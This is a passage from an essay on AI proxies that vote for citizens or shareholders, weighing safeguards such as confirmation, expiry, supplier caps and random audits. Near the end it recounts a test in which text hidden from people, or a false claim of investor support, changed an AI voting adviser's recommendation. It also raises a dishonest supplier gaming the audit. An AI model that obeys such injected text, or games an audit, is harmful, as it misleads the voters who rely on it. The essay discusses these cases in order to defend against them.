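Shareholders and DAO members who dislike how others vote can quickly sell their shares or tokens, and the people in charge can take a falling price as a warning. Citizens can leave only by emigrating, which Hume thought was no real choice for a poor peasant, so a voting system that fails them does more damage and officials get less warning.

In both settings, people who own more also get more votes. *DAO-AI*, a 2025 study of an AI voter, measures how much voting power sided with the software and compares that with the figure for the typical human voter. The test suits a system where votes follow ownership, but a high score partly reflects agreement with wealthy voters. A DAO also doesn't have to keep votes secret or stop people from selling them. In Arbitrum, a service called LobbyFi openly auctions voting power.

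Event Horizon was never certain that each agent belonged to a different person, and it resorted to blocking suspicious internet connections. An electoral register largely solves that problem. Politics may also interest people more than company meetings do, so citizens might check their proxies more often than investors check their funds. But most investors do nothing even with money at stake, so it would be rash to design a public scheme that is safe only if its users pay attention.

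### Which votes people should cast themselves

The most valuable safeguard is to have people vote for officeholders themselves and to allow proxies only on policy questions. This preserves both the threat of being voted out, which keeps the mayor honest, and an election day on which everyone can see whether she has lost. One of Exxon's two options already draws a similar line. It excludes contested elections of directors and certain transactions, according to Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*.

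This rule disadvantages people who do not vote. If poorer citizens stay at home, personal elections will continue to underrepresent them in the contests that matter most. A town that adopts the rule should spend money on getting them to the polls.

The line is also easy to cross. Qatar's 2024 referendum was formally a policy question, but it ended elections to the legislature. Proxies would have to be barred from votes on electoral law, term limits, recalls, emergency powers, control of the police, and the rules on proxies themselves. Among the remaining questions, a town could start with decisions it can easily reverse, such as funding a festival, rather than ones it can't, such as closing a hospital.

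Event Horizon proposed a different limit, under which its pool would abstain if a vote was close and the pool was likely to decide it. This protects a DAO from a faulty experiment, but in a public vote it would exclude the votes of citizens who use proxies when those votes could change the result. A close result should instead trigger a personal vote by everyone.

### Confirming, asking and expiring

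Requiring the owner to confirm each vote protects her consent and keeps her able to surprise the mayor, but it would give up most of the gain in turnout. Event Horizon's turnout rose when agents could vote without their users doing anything, and it would probably have stayed low if users had needed to confirm each vote.

Confirmation fails as a safeguard when owners approve their proxy's choices out of habit. A town can measure how far this has gone by having the app ask for the owner's choice before showing the proxy's on a random tenth of ballots. If owners approve 98% of the proxy's choices when they see them first, but make the same choice only 85% of the time when they don't, the proxy's suggestion has changed about 13 votes in 100. If that figure rises from year to year, confirmation is turning into standing authority.

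Schneier and Sanders propose a proxy that votes alone when it is sure and asks its owner when it is not. Suppose that over two years it is sure about 240 bills, where it is right 95% of the time, and unsure about 60, where it is right 60% of the time. If it votes on all 300, it makes 12 + 24 = 36 mistakes. If it asks about the 60, it makes 12. At ten minutes a bill, the owner spends 10 hours on those 60, compared with 50 hours if she decided all 300 herself.

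This protects accuracy only if the software is reliably right when it is confident. If it is right on just 85% of the bills it is confident about, it makes 36 mistakes on them without asking about any. Repeating the question does not help much, because Claude hardly ever changed its answer in Qi and colleagues' test, even when it was wrong. The AI Frontiers excerpt suggests that a proxy could guess its owner's answer to real or simulated questions and then check with her, so that both learn how reliable it is. Some of those checks should cover bills on which the proxy is confident, or she will never find out that its confidence is misplaced.

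An expiry date stops a proxy from voting indefinitely for someone who has forgotten about it, moved away or died. American securities rules normally limit a shareholder's proxy to one annual meeting, so Exxon needed the regulator's assurance that it would not enforce them against its new scheme. Davis Polk, the law firm that worked on the scheme with Exxon, stresses that shareholders can cancel at any time and will get a yearly reminder. But a shareholder who ignores the reminder stays enrolled, whereas an expiry date would return her vote to her unless she renewed.

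The Internet Computer, a network whose token holders can set their votes to follow someone else's, adopted a form of expiry. Holders must vote, choose whom to follow or reconfirm their choice every six months. Under the design in *Periodic confirmation*, the voting power of those who do none of these starts to fall after six months and reaches its minimum a month later.

The rule removes inactive votes but does not necessarily spread power. One member calculated on the network's forum that the foundation behind the network still controlled more than 80% of the vote on three kinds of proposal, though its share had fallen on two and risen on the third. A public scheme could not reduce a citizen's vote in this way, but it could end her proxy's authority shortly before each general election and leave her free to vote in person. To renew the proxy, she should have to answer some new questions,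 because if she could renew it with a single tap, it would keep voting on her opinions from four years ago. Even then, busy people would let their proxies lapse more often than retired people would, so part of the turnout gap would return.

### Suppliers the voter can leave

Using several independent suppliers helps voters remove governments peacefully, because no single company can then decide who wins. A company that runs the proxies of 30% of voters can reverse a 51 to 49 result by changing one in thirty of its clients' votes. If the law limits each supplier to 5% of voters, a company would have to change one in five, which clients and auditors would be much more likely to notice.

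The Cosmos proposal sets a similar cap of 5% on the votes that one company can cast for members who stay silent. Critics replied that only three companies exceed it, and two of those never vote. The proposer admits that a company could evade the cap by splitting into several. A public scheme would have to trace who owned each supplier. It would also have to limit how many clients each supplier could take, because discounting the votes of people who chose a popular supplier would make their votes count for less than other people's.

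Competition does not guarantee variety either. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, control over 90% of the market for advice on shareholder votes, according to political scientist Andrew Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. He imagines three AI systems replacing them and companies working out which wording each one favours. Models from different developers may also share a bias. The communications firm Kekst CNC asked four leading models about nearly 50 contests between companies and activist investors. The models backed the activists in 45% of cases and the company in 37%, while ISS and Glass Lewis backed the company in about 55%, according to *Proxy Voting* (2026). In Qi and colleagues' study, models from two developers made some of the same errors.

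*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that if every member looks for someone more competent to vote for them, too much power can end up with a few delegates. Suppose a group has 101 members who judge a question independently. One is right 80% of the time and the other 100 are each right 60% of the time. Their majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if they all hand their votes to the best member, the group will be right only 80% of the time. A million proxies running on one model could lose the benefit of independent judgement in the same way.

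A voter can limit a supplier's power by storing her information herself. A reader of Free Systems describes keeping his notes on his own computer and renting only the reasoning from an AI company, so he could switch companies without losing much. Another wants personal political agents that belong to the citizen, are open to inspection and run on several models. Such a proxy could run the same notes through three models and ask its owner whenever they disagreed, since disagreement would be a better sign of doubt than one model's confidence. It would cost more and require some skill, and a controlling husband could get at a file on the family computer more easily than one in a company's data centre. Hall also sees a risk that governments will shut down agents that spread ideas they dislike, and that companies will do the same when users' interests conflict with their own.

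### Software that only advises

AI that informs voters or helps them discuss a question, but never casts a vote, protects the most functions of an election. The mayor still faces voters, losers know that their neighbours chose the result, and nobody has to audit a machine's guesses. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with several chapters on similar uses, including one on helping people turn everyday experience into arguments that others in a debate will recognise. But people who lack time to vote still don't vote, and Hidalgo's thousands of bills still go unread.

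Fulay and colleagues describe a middle course that Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore proposed for investors. About 150 randomly chosen shareholders would discuss the moral questions a fund faces and write guidelines for its manager. A town could convene a similar group of residents, with AI helping to brief them. Most residents would not take part, but everyone could see who had decided and why.

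Advice can also become a kind of delegation if it is influential enough. Hall cites research suggesting that a recommendation from the proxy adviser ISS may move shareholder votes by 20 percentage points, although investors are free to ignore it. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, already advises companies and activists to prepare for AI as deliberately as they do for human advisers.

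Hall tested how easily someone could mislead an AI adviser. He described his views on corporate governance to a model and asked about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks. The model recommended voting against it, for reasons he recognised as his own. When he added text to the proposal that the model could read but a person could not see, the model changed its recommendation. Another adviser, which he modelled on ISS, agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 proposals. It was harder to sway, but it changed its recommendation on a Disney proposal when he added a visible section claiming that major investors supported it.

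Hall says the first trick took him about ten minutes, and he concludes that people should treat AI as one adviser among many. Election officials could make such tricks harder by publishing one plain text of every ballot question for all software to read. Suppliers could also test small changes in wording and warn the user when one reverses the advice.

### Auditing the proxies

A town that lets software cast votes should compare those votes with real voters' choices every time. Officials would first record every proxy's vote, then draw a random sample of the people the proxies represent by public lottery and ask them to vote in person. If officials drew the sample first, a dishonest supplier could make its proxies vote faithfully for only the people in it.

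The audit must not reveal how anyone voted. At the polling station, each sampled voter could receive a sealed slip recording her proxy's vote, mark her own ballot without opening the slip, and put both in an unmarked envelope. Officials would then compare the pairs without knowing whose they were.

For each pair, the audit records +1 if the voter chose the mayor and her proxy did not, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if they agreed. The average is the correction to add to the mayor's share. If 15% of pairs differ and the differences nearly cancel out, the variance of these scores is about 0.15. The sample needed to measure the correction to within one percentage point at 95% confidence is

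n = 1.96² × 0.15 / 0.01² ≈ 5,760

or about 5,800 people. An ordinary poll with the same margin would need about 9,600, because it would have to measure the mayor's whole share and not only the proxies' error.

In the town where 52% of 100,000 voters back the mayor, proxies that misread 15% of each side give her 51.4%. In a sample of 5,800 voters, about 452 would vote for her against their proxy's choice and 418 would do the opposite. The difference of 34 people is 0.6% of the sample. Adding those 0.6 points to her proxy result brings her estimated share back to 52%, give or take a point. The table shows the typical result in three cases.

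| What the proxies do | Mayor's share by proxy | Correction from the audit | Mayor's real share, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread 15% of each side | 51.4% | +0.6 | 51% to 53% |
| Misread 20% of her supporters and 10% of her opponents | 46.4% | +5.6 | 51% to 53% |
| Misread 15% of each side, when only 50.5% back her | 50.35% | +0.15 | 49.5% to 51.5% |

The audit catches the lopsided errors that would have removed a mayor most people wanted. In the last row, the audit cannot determine the winner, so the town would have to hold a full personal vote. The town should adopt that rule beforehand and keep enough polling stations to hold the vote. Halving the margin of error requires sampling four times as many people, about 23,000. Sampling helps a very small town little, since one with 1,000 voters would have to ask about 850 of them.

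Those figures assume that everyone in the sample votes. If 40% don't, and their proxies understate the mayor's support by 4 points while the rest are accurate, the overall error is 1.6 points but the audit finds none. The town could pay people in the sample and require them to turn up, as with jury service. The audit is also less precise for small groups. If one voter in ten belongs to a minority, the sample includes about 580 of them, and the margin for that group is more than 3 points. Even that check would require marking the envelopes by group, which weakens secrecy.

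A private ballot would expose some cases in which a husband or employer had set the proxy, because the victim could vote differently. But the audit cannot detect that owners have slowly adopted their proxies' opinions, since the two would then agree. To detect that, the town would need to compare the votes of a randomly chosen group who had never had proxies with everyone else's over several years. The audit also cannot show how the proxies would have voted if the mayor had padded the road contract, because it compares votes on her actual record. The town would still need the test with two versions of her file, and would have to repeat it whenever a supplier updated its model.
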